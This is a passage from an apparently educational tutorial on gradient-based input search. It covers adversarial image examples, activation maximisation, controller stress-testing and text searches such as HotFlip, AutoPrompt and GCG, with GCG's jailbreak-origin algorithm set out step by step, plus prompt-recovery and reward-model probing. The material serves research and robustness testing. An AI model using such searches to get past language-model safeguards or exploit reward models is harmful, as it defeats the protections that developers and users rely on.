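Under a per-pixel limit, each vᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other components do. Each term gᵢvᵢ can therefore be maximised separately, by changing component i by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign:

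v = ε sign(g), which raises J by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|

If the gradient of J is (4, 1) and each pixel can change by at most 1, the signed step (1, 1) raises J by 5. The longest allowed step along the gradient is (1, 0.25), which raises J by only 4.25. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length of √2, the longest step along the gradient raises J by 5.83, compared with 5 for the signed step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the signed step, which takes only one gradient, and called it the fast gradient sign method. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the method's Euclidean counterpart as "Fast Gradient L₂".

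The signed step can have a large effect even when every change is invisible. Take a colour image with 150,528 values and suppose that the derivative of a logit with respect to each one has size 0.01. Let each value change by at most 1/255, the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The signed step raises the logit by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the class by about 365. Changing every value by the same amount with random signs makes most of the effects cancel. The average change in the logit is then zero, and its standard deviation is

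√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The signed step has 388 times the effect of a typical random step of the same size, because the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. The derivative of 0.01 is only an illustration, and the ratio is the same whenever all the derivatives are the same size. This difference in effect is why none of Fleuret's 1,000 random images changed the classifier's label.

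### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that image classifiers have them. They looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l while keeping all its values between 0 and 1. Since they could not solve this exactly, they minimised

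c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

for different values of c, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Changes with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel made one small network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

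More surprisingly, some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100, while larger random noise caused no errors there. The same digits caused only a 2.7% error rate in a third network with a different design. Szegedy and colleagues also found that altered digits carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they were not just accidents of one training run.

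#### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that adversarial examples can exist without such pockets. If a model responds linearly to n inputs with weights of average size m, the signed step changes its output by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. The calculation with 150,528 colour values is an example.

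Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence was a logistic regression, which has no nonlinear layers. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and one signed step with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%. (Changes of this size are visible, but the digits remain easy to read because they are almost purely black and white.) The same step made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training on signed-step examples reduced the error on such examples to 17.9%. Training on images with random changes of ±ε left it at 86.2%, which fits their argument, since random changes mostly cancel.

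But the linear account is too simple for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its signed-step version lie in different linear regions, and that the signed direction crosses more boundaries than a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation, and it does refute the claim that one linear formula covers both images. But the argument can still hold under the weaker assumption that the slopes stay roughly the same on average over a very short distance.

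That assumption fails for larger changes. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the 2018 survey reports error rates of 63–69% for single signed steps of 2 to 32 grey levels, so making the step sixteen times as large caused few additional errors. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that successful changes align less with the original gradient as the allowed distance grows, and some point partly against it. A search that recomputes the gradient can find these changes, but a single step cannot.

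Adding up many small effects explains why adversarial examples are easy to find, but not why training produces networks with such gradients when people are not fooled by the same images. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks use patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. In toy models, reducing superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a full-size image classifier, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples in real networks is weaker.

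Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network confidently assigned to one class and measured in how many directions these images vary. For a standard ImageNet network, the images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every image, so a small change is always enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust. But each collected image was made by changing random noise only until the network's confidence reached a threshold. If this takes only a small change, the images remain nearly as varied as the noise, so the high dimension and the short distance may largely be the same observation. Like Gorton and Lewis, Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed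 on an explanation.

### Activation maximisation and its noise

Activation maximisation uses the same loop to find which inputs a given part of a network responds to. The researcher chooses a unit, a direction or a class logit, starts from noise or a blank image, and removes the limit ε so that the search can build a whole picture. The picture may not be a reliable guide to what that part responds to.

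A researcher could instead look up which photographs in a collection activate the unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that this can leave the cause unclear. A unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The most informative image may also be missing from the collection.

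Without a constraint, the search usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that raised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network labelled it a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine coloured speckle.

One cause is that a classifier learns to tell classes apart, which does not require recognising whether an image is realistic. Fleuret compares this with guessing a person's sex from height. Suppose men average 176 cm and women 163 cm, with both heights normally distributed and a standard deviation of 7 cm for each. The log-odds that a person is a man are then 8 at 200 cm and 35 at 300 cm. They rise by the same amount with every centimetre, so gradient ascent on them would never stop, even though nobody is three metres tall.

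The noise is fine-grained because most of the possible changes to an image are fine-grained. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and in a square grid of pixels about three-quarters of these waves have more than half the maximum frequency along at least one axis. Natural images contain little of this fine detail. Their power at frequency k falls roughly as 1/k², so a wave with 50 cycles across the image typically has 1/2,500 of the power of a wave with one cycle. A network's gradient has no such built-in decline. It often has large high-frequency components, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and each step adds these to the image.

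Newer architectures have the same problem. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Salvatore and colleagues searched the inputs of CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that scores how well an image matches a text. Real photographs score about 0.3 for a simple description such as "an image of a cat". The search found images that look like noise but score 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and similar images that score 0.6 for a string of random letters.

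The result also depends on how the network was trained. Salvatore and colleagues ran their search on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In the most robust of these, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes, with no added constraint on the image. For ordinary networks, researchers need some way to steer the search away from noise.

### Four ways to get recognisable pictures

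#### Penalties

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

J(x) = a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while a smooth rise from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. Other penalties discourage extreme pixel values. A researcher can also blur the image slightly at every step, which works even when the blurring operation has no derivative.

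Fleuret's penalty compares the image with a blurred copy of itself at several scales and adds up the squared differences, which favours images whose energy is spread over many frequencies. With this penalty, a 250-step search on the image classifier VGG16, starting from faint noise, produced pictures with recognisable parts of turtles, lizards and spiders. The number and arrangement of the parts were often wrong. The picture for "king crab" also contained rectangular shapes, which Fleuret thinks probably come from photographs of crabs on restaurant tables.

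These penalties assume that smooth images are the informative ones. If a unit responds to fine texture, a smoothness penalty removes the evidence of it. Researchers also usually choose the weight λ by taste, raising it until the picture looks good. Penalties on neighbouring pixels don't control the overall composition, so a picture for "bell pepper" may show pieces of several peppers scattered over the image.

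#### Searching over frequencies

A second remedy represents the image as a sum of waves and searches over their strengths and positions, z. An inverse Fourier transform turns z into an image, and the backward pass continues through this transform to z. Zhu and Cangelosi write that this method inherently suppresses high-frequency noise.

Switching from pixels to Fourier coefficients makes no difference by itself to plain gradient steps. Apart from a constant factor, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinate axes, and the gradient rotates with them, so the image follows the same path as before. The method helps if the researcher also scales the waves, for example by dividing each coefficient by its frequency k before the transform. The division affects both the gradient and the resulting change to the image, so a step moves a wave of frequency k only 1/k² as far. Zhu and Cangelosi's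 printed algorithm doesn't include this scaling. Their pictures may owe more to the random transformations they also use, or to details the printed algorithm leaves out.

A stricter version, MACO (Fel and colleagues, 2023), fixes the strength of every wave at its value in natural images and searches only over the positions of the crests. The search therefore cannot add fine noise by strengthening high frequencies. But MACO assumes that every unit's ideal image has the same mixture of frequencies as an ordinary photograph, so it cannot produce unusually strong stripes for a unit that responds to them.

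#### Random transformations

The third remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before computing each gradient. The search then raises the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image instead of the activation for one exact arrangement of pixels.

Under the linear approximation, averaging over shifts is equivalent to averaging shifted copies of the gradient. If the image moves sideways by one pixel half the time, stripes that alternate at every pixel swap places and cancel completely in the average. A wave 50 pixels long keeps 99.8% of its strength. Shifts therefore remove the finest detail without anyone choosing a penalty for it.

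This assumes that the unit's response survives small movements of the image. If a unit responds only at one exact position or orientation, the picture won't show that. It also won't show a real response to single-pixel patterns, which a researcher looking for weaknesses in the network might particularly want to know about.

#### Searching the input of a generator

The strongest remedy uses a second network, a generator G, that turns a short list of numbers h into an image. The search changes h to raise a(G(h)), and the backward pass runs through both networks. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, h has 4,096 numbers and the image has 154,587 colour values. Its developers trained the generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's internal activations, with an additional loss that rewarded realism.

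A change to one component of h alters many pixels together, so the images have much better colours and overall structure. However, the realism comes from the generator's training and would appear even if the target network had learned only fragments. If the generator can't produce whatever excites the unit, the search returns the best image the generator can produce, with no sign that anything is missing. The images also varied little and resembled the nine photographs that excited each unit most. Later researchers added noise at every step and a learned penalty on h to increase the variety.

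#### Variety and rival units

A single image can mislead even when it is clear, because searches from different random starts often give similar images although a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. One unit in CaffeNet, for example, responded to both human and lion faces. To find more of the things a unit responds to, researchers have started the search from averages of different groups of photographs, or added a term that pushes the new image away from an earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues note that both methods add settings that someone has to choose, such as how different two images should be.

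The picture may also fit a similar class just as well. Raising the "hartebeest" logit tends to raise the "impala" logit too, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximizing the log-probability of "hartebeest" instead avoids this, because a higher "impala" logit lowers it.

#### Results on vision transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi combined frequencies with random transformations. They ran 1,000 steps on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and on three convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots, but the transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. The transformer's first two layers responded to fine dots, lines and stripes. By the fifth layer, the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image.

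Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to attention, which lets every image patch use information from every other patch, but their study cannot establish this. The transformer was also much larger, with about 86 million parameters compared with about 26 million in the largest convolutional network. The same search settings may suit convolutional networks better, and the comparison relies on the researchers' descriptions of the pictures.

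Real images remain an alternative to gradient search, though it can help to show only parts of them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from a vision transformer's activations. Early features often responded to only a few patches, sometimes a single one, so complete photographs weren't very useful for interpreting them. Showing the patches with the highest activations was more informative, and because the patches came from real photographs, no penalty or generator had shaped them.

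### Breaking a controller

The same search works for inputs other than images, and for networks that are part of a larger system. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) searched for inputs that would make neural controllers break their requirements. In their main test, a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory, controlled a simulated steam condenser. The input was the steam flow, which could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01 over 35 seconds. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds.

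A robustness value measures how close each run comes to breaking the requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, and zero at the boundary. The objective, which is the negative of this value, is not differentiable everywhere because it depends on the worst moment of the run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore find that moment and the nearest state that would break the requirement, then reduce the squared distance between that state and the actual state at that moment.

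The condenser and its controller form a loop, in which the controller's output changes the pressure and the pressure becomes the controller's next input. The method therefore has to compute the gradient backwards through time, from the worst moment to the start of the run. It uses linear approximations of the whole loop, which the modelling software Simulink can supply at points along the run. It then changes the steam flow at each moment and clips it to the allowed range. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover controllers with ReLUs.

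From three constant steam flows, the gradient search reduced the robustness value from 0.206, 0.241 and 0.171 to about 0.0003 or less each time, but never below zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined it with two gradient-free methods. One was uniform random sampling. The other was simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, less often as the search goes on. The gradient search took over when random sampling had gone 50 attempts without improvement, or annealing 30. Each method had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds:

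| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling with gradients | Simulated annealing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the requirement | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Average lowest robustness value | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average time (seconds) | over 60 | over 60 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Average number of simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |

Neither part of the combination succeeded alone. Random sampling and annealing stayed well away from the boundary. The gradient search came very close to it from each of three starts, but needed other starts to cross it. The violations were small, about 0.002 in a pressure band 0.5 wide, and a longer time limit might have let annealing find one. The test also covered only one system with a narrow input range. Even so, a result of 50 out of 50 against none is strong evidence that gradients helped on this problem.

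### Choosing the step size, stopping rule and restarts

The step size has to be large enough for the search to reach every allowed input and small enough for it to settle near the best one. With signed steps, a search that starts at one edge of the allowed range may have to cross its full width, 2ε, so the step size times the number of steps should be comfortably more than 2ε. Durgule's 20 steps of 0.25ε add up to 5ε. A raw gradient step changes length with the gradient, so rescaling it to a fixed length, as Athitsos did, makes the step size easier to choose.

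With a fixed step size, the search eventually moves back and forth, as in the two-neuron example. Yaghoubi and Fainekos multiply the step size by a constant after every improvement and divide it by the same constant after every failure. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), adapts the step size to the search's progress and the number of steps available. In their tests, it kept improving after searches with fixed steps had levelled off. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each component separately, often finds adversarial examples faster than plain gradient steps, according to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022). Salvatore and colleagues sometimes needed Adam for CLIP, and sometimes had to add noise or momentum for robust networks.

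When to stop the search depends on its purpose. To show that an input with the desired effect exists, the search can stop at its first success. To find the worst case, it should continue until the objective has clearly levelled off, then return the best input found, which may not be the last. Fleuret's fifteen-step searches show why stopping early is risky. The photograph of a dog got its final wrong label by the seventh step, but the label of a second photograph changed from "desktop computer" to "desk" only at the fourteenth, so a ten-step search would have missed the change.

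Many searches level off quickly. Durgule saw the loss flatten before the twentieth step. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered the network's accuracy only slightly. Running a few searches for ten times as long is a practical way to check whether more steps change the result. The final image should also be rounded to 8 bits and run through the network again, because rounding can erase changes smaller than half a grey level.

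The right number of restarts depends on how often a single run succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability s, at least one of R runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)^R

A 95% chance requires 14 runs if s is 20% and 299 if s is 1%. A small pilot gives a rough estimate of s, although a pilot with no successes only shows that s is probably low.

Restarts add little for some models. Madry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts from random points near an image and found that the final losses were all close together. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) states that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on models trained for robustness. Both can be true because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image close to the decision boundary. The paper's attack draws each new starting point at half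 the distance of the smallest successful change so far, which concentrates the search where it could find a smaller one.

Restarts can also mislead if the network's output varies randomly between runs. The stochastic-smoothing paper tests a classifier that adds noise internally and can reject an image. With enough repetitions, it would probably reject even an unaltered image at least once. A fair test of such a model measures how often the same input succeeds over repeated runs.

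## Searching text, where inputs are discrete

Unlike an image, text cannot change in small steps. A language model receives text as a list of token numbers. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 3,291 need not resemble token 3,290, and there is no token 3,290.5. As a function of text, J is defined only at separate points, so it has no derivative.

The model's first operation replaces each token with its embedding. The later operations are smooth or piecewise linear, as in an image network, so J has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But very few points in the embedding space correspond to a token. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. A step along the gradient almost always ends at a point that is not any token's embedding.

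To handle discrete inputs, a text search can move only between real tokens, using the gradient to choose the moves, or it can let the token vectors move freely and turn them back into tokens later.

### Predicting the effect of every swap

Looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with the embeddings (0, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0), and stack these as the rows of a matrix E. The one-hot vector for B is h = (0, 1, 0), and

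hE = 0·(0, 0) + 1·(0, −1) + 0·(1, 0) = (0, −1)

which is B's embedding. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT*, picking out a row by its number has no derivative, but the multiplication does. It also gives an answer for vectors such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) that stand for no token, so J has a slope with respect to every entry of h. If g is the gradient of J with respect to the embedding, the chain rule gives the slope for token w as g · e_w, where e_w is w's embedding.

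Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these slopes to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. Replacing a with b changes the one-hot vector by −1 at a's place and +1 at b's place. The linear approximation therefore predicts

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂h_b − ∂J/∂h_a = g · (e_b − e_a)

One backward pass computes g at every position in the text, and a matrix multiplication then gives a prediction for every token at every position. For 20 positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, that covers 1,005,120 possible swaps. The old token's term, g · e_a, is the same for all candidates at one position, so it matters only when comparing swaps at different positions.

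These predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose that the objective is

J(e) = e₁ − 2e₂ − 3e₂²

and the current token is A, at (0, 0). The gradient is (1, −2 − 6e₂), which is (1, −2) at A.

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change in J | Actual change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, −1) | 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−1) = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 1 | 1 |

The prediction ranks B first, but swapping A for B lowers J. The term −3e₂² has a slope of zero at A, so it doesn't affect the gradient there, but it subtracts 3 at B. The direction is still correct, since moving a tenth of the way from A to B would raise J by 0.17, close to the predicted 0.2. An image search could take that shorter step, but a text search can't make part of a swap.

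Running one forward pass on each candidate reveals the mistake and shows that C is the best choice. This is why most text searches since HotFlip use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then choose among them with forward passes.

### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

HotFlip changed single characters to make a classifier assign news articles to the wrong topic. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly changed texts and extends each one. They recomputed the gradient after every change and added up the predicted effects. With b texts in the beam and up to r changes, this takes about b × r forward and backward passes. Scoring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

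With a beam of 10 and changes limited to 10% of the characters, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Changing one letter in the word "mood" switched the classifier's label for a story about the township of Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The changes had little effect on people who sorted the articles themselves, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

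Fooling the classifier by changing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by one with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not change common function words. They could change the predicted sentiment of just 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had judged correctly. The number is low because of the strict rules as well as the search. Without such rules, the search could easily replace "good" with "bad", but that swap should change the predicted sentiment.

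Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added the forward-pass check. They searched for prompts that would reveal what a language model already knows, without training it further. For sentiment, they placed a few "trigger" tokens after a film review, followed by a blank for the model to fill in. They searched for triggers that made the model likely to fill the blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. At each step, they used the gradient to shortlist k replacements for one trigger token, ran the model on all k, and kept the best. They drew up the shortlist on one batch of reviews and scored it on another, which made them less likely to choose a trigger because of quirks in a few examples.

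The best triggers Shin and colleagues found for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt they had written by hand. For BERT, a smaller model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The comparison used only one hand-written prompt, so some of the gap may come from an unlucky choice of wording.

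#### The algorithm step by step

The next method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its starting point is an ideal that nobody can afford, which is to try every possible single-token swap and make the best one. GCG approximates this as follows, with J written as an objective to raise:

1. Choose a starting text of n tokens and compute J.
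2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the slope of J for every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest slopes.
4. Create B candidate texts. Each is a copy of the current text with one position, chosen at random, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run a forward pass on each candidate and compute its exact J.
6. Make the best candidate the new current text, and return to step 2.

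*Talking Nonsense* (2024) gives typical settings of n = 20, k = 256, B = 256 and 1,000 repetitions. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the shortlists would hold 5,120 of about a million possible swaps, and each step would test about 5% of the shortlisted swaps. Testing every possible swap exactly would take over 3,900 times as many forward passes.

AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions at every step. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this small change substantially improves results at the same computational complexity. Drawing the candidates at random also limits the effect of bad predictions. In the three-token example, a search that always made the top-ranked swap would choose B, but one that tested a random sample of the shortlist would usually test C too.

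The new text in step 6 can score lower than the old one because the algorithm compares the candidates only with each other. This can help the search move away from a poor text, but the program should store the best text so far separately.

GCG can also get stuck because it changes one token at a time. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", it has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and if both score badly, the search may never get there. The starting text therefore matters. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 prompts, had a model write 100 responses to each, and then searched for different prompts that made the same responses likely. In 90% of cases, searches that started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt came closer to its effect than searches that started from arbitrary tokens.

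GCG usually finds gibberish. In one example from Melamed and colleagues, the original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's reconstruction was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", while the search found a jumble of word fragments from several languages. The jumble's effect on the model was much closer to the original's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 4.4 for the jumble and 16.3 for GPT-4's version. Adding a penalty for unnatural text, or restricting the search to common English tokens, did not bring the prompts closer in effect to the originals.

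Researchers have since used GCG for other purposes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), for example, runs it for 3,000 steps to recover the prompt behind a generated picture. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar adapted it to activation maximisation in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024). Their version keeps a population of prompts that strike different balances between activating a chosen unit and reading like ordinary text, so a researcher can see how much activation drops as the prompts become more fluent.

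### The answers a reward model scores highest and lowest

Christian and colleagues could rank single-token answers without a gradient, because even the largest vocabularies had only about 256,000 tokens. A vocabulary that size allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to try, so they used GCG for answers longer than one token.

The question stays fixed and the answer changes. The objective is the reward model's score, or its negative when searching for the worst answer. Christian and colleagues studied one 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. They started from nanoGCG, an open implementation of GCG, and gave it a squared-error loss on the reward. They also added several changes from Faster-GCG, a later variant, because ordinary GCG tended to loop when the answer had only two to five tokens. Step 6 probably causes these loops. If the search must move even when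 every candidate is worse, its best next move is often to swap the old token back, and a short text offers few other options.

They asked for the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever, first "in one word" and then without that limit. Some searches started from a row of x's, others from a sensible answer or a list of words. The table gives some of the results, leaving out symbols and most of the longer strings.

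| Question | Starting text | What the search found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing, in one word | x's | "LIFE." with asterisks | 9.4 |
| Worst thing, in one word | x's | "regret" with asterisks | 4.6 |
| Best thing | x's | A string including "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" | 9.7 |
| Best thing | A statement that the question is subjective | A string including "no universal best thing ever" | 9.3 |
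| Worst thing | x's | A string including "This famous response WINS!" | 7.5 |
| Best thing, lowest score | "LOVE", "felicity" and other top-scoring words | Fragments of program code | −16.3 |
| Best thing, lowest score | x's | Fragments of program code | −17.0 |
| Worst thing, lowest score | x's | Fragments of program code | −16.0 |

On the "greatest thing" question, this model's best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6, and its worst scored −9.6. Sequences of two or three tokens extended that range to 9.4 and −12.6. Part of the gain at the top may be a reward for formatting rather than for a better answer, because chatbots use asterisks to produce bold type.

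Christian and colleagues found that answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst" questions, especially "worst", while code fragments scored badly for both. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained emojis, and many were ungrammatical. The top-scoring answers they found to "worst" questions scored lower than those to "best" questions, so the model may give negative words lower scores even where they are appropriate.

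A more troubling result is that the word "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that scored only how well a word answers the question should not place the same word among the worst answers to two opposite questions. Christian and colleagues had found the same pattern with other names for groups of people when they ranked single tokens. They think such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the model learned to give them low scores regardless of context. This explanation fits the results, but they could not examine the training data to confirm it.

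The scores are certain, since each is the output of a forward pass, but it is unknown whether these are the best and worst possible answers. Two searches for the best answer to the same question ended at different strings, with scores of 9.7 and 9.3, so at least one of them missed the best answer. The results also come from a handful of searches on a single model, and Christian and colleagues present them as a proof of concept without testing the patterns statistically. Restricting a search to one token would test the method with little compute. The search should end at "LOVE", because the complete ranking has already shown that no token scores higher.

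### Continuous relaxations

The alternative to swapping tokens is to relax the problem by letting the search use vectors that don't correspond to any token. Ordinary gradient steps then work as they do for images. Ben-Tov and Sharif group these methods together and note that some project the vectors back to real tokens during the search and others only afterwards.

#### Free embeddings

The simplest relaxation changes the embeddings directly. For ten positions in GPT-2 small, the search adjusts 7,680 numbers, each of which can take any value. Researchers call the result a soft prompt and often use it to adapt a model to a task, which doesn't require a prompt that someone could type.

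If the aim is to find a text, it matters a great deal whether the embeddings found by the search correspond to tokens. In the three-token example, J(e) = e₁ − 2e₂ − 3e₂² is highest in e₂ at −1/3 and rises without limit as e₁ increases. An unconstrained search would therefore keep increasing e₁ while e₂ approached −1/3, and only token C lies even roughly in that direction. A real network's objective usually won't keep rising in such a simple way, but the network wasn't trained on free embeddings or blends of tokens, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

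Choosing the nearest token at the end doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose a free search stops at (1, −1/3), where J is 1.33, and the vocabulary contains tokens at (1, −0.9) and (0.3, −1/3). The first token is closer, at a distance of 0.57 compared with 0.70, but its J is only 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the second. This happens because distance weights both coordinates equally, while J falls much faster along the second coordinate than along the first. With several positions, the errors also interact, because the best token at one position depends on the tokens chosen at the others.

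Ebrahimi and colleagues found some evidence that vectors near a token are a poor substitute for real text. They trained one classifier on articles with HotFlip's character swaps and another on articles with small adversarial changes to their embeddings. HotFlip fooled the original classifier 98% of the time, the one trained on embedding changes 87% of the time, and the one trained on real swaps 69% of the time. The comparison favours training on real swaps because the test also used swaps, but someone who can only edit text would make swaps too.

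#### Distributions over tokens

A tighter relaxation uses the same mixtures of tokens as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, but without the random noise. At each position, a softmax assigns weights to the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The search can no longer move arbitrarily far from the embeddings, because an average always lies between the embeddings it combines. With only three embeddings, A, B and C, the search stays inside the triangle they form.

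The best point in that triangle is still a mixture of tokens, five-sixths C and one-sixth B, where J is 1.08, compared with 1 for C alone. Taking the token with the largest weight gives C, which is the right answer here. But if only A and B were available, the best mixture would be two-thirds A and one-third B, with a J of 0.33, while A and B alone score 0 and −1. A researcher who reported 0.33 would be reporting the score of an input that no one can write as text.

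Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, built a search called SODA on such mixtures. Its task is to recover a prompt from the logits that a model produced in response to it. Success is easy to recognise, because the error falls to zero when the search has the original prompt. SODA starts with equal weights, so the model's first input is the average of all its embeddings at every position. Each step then works as follows:

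1. The search computes the gradient of the error with respect to the raw scores that enter the softmax.
2. It updates these scores with a modified version of Adam and shrinks them slightly towards zero.
3. It takes the highest-scoring token at each position and runs the model on those real tokens.
4. It stops if the error on the real tokens is essentially zero.

The search also occasionally clears Adam's memory of past gradients and, less often, restarts from random scores. Skapars and colleagues found the shrinking crucial to SODA's performance. It probably helps by keeping the softmax from saturating.

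SODA was tested on random token sequences, so it could not succeed by guessing likely English. On a small model with 33 million parameters, it recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs exactly, 66% of eight-token inputs and 13.6% of ten-token inputs. Vocabulary size mattered more than model size. SODA recovered 92% of five-token inputs from GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but only 67% from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

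The information available to the objective matters as much as the search method. With very short inputs and one output token, SODA recovered the input 99.9% of the time when given all the logits, but only 0.7% of the time when given just the token the model chose. Many different prompts can produce the same output token, so that token alone isn't enough to identify the original prompt.

#### Projecting during the search

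SODA checks real tokens at every step, but its gradient always comes from the mixture. Skapars and colleagues describe a method called PEZ, which keeps a free vector for each position but computes the gradient at the nearest real token's embedding, then applies that gradient to the free vector. The model therefore processes only real tokens. Small steps add up in the free vector until a different token becomes the nearest one.

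This method computes the gradient at the nearest token but uses it to update the free vector. If the two are far apart, the gradient may be a poor guide to which way the vector should move. Projecting only at the end keeps the gradient exact throughout, but the search can end at a vector with no good token nearby.

*ContextBench* (2025) is a set of tests for finding text that activates chosen features inside a language model. The paper describes soft prompts and Gumbel-softmax as early attempts that partly succeeded on smaller models.

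### Recovering a text from its hidden states

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran a clear test of projecting only at the end. When GPT-2 small reads a text, its last layer produces a hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, at each position. Some systems send these vectors between computers on the assumption that they hide the text. Słowikowski and Majewski tried to recover the text from them, using the model's weights.

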